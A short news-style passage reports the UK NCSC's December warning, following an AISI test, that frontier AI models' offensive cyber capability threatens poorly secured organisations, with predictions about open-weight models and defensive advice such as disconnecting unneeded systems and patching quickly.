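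The NCSC took a stronger position on 1 December, after AISI's test on Zero Energy. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. The agency also cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and it expects defenders could detect such attacks.

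The NCSC asks each organisation to reconsider its own exposure, but doesn't set a threshold for uplift. It warns that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027, when refusals and verified access will no longer keep that capability from attackers. It advises organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet, replace systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and install updates on the rest within hours.
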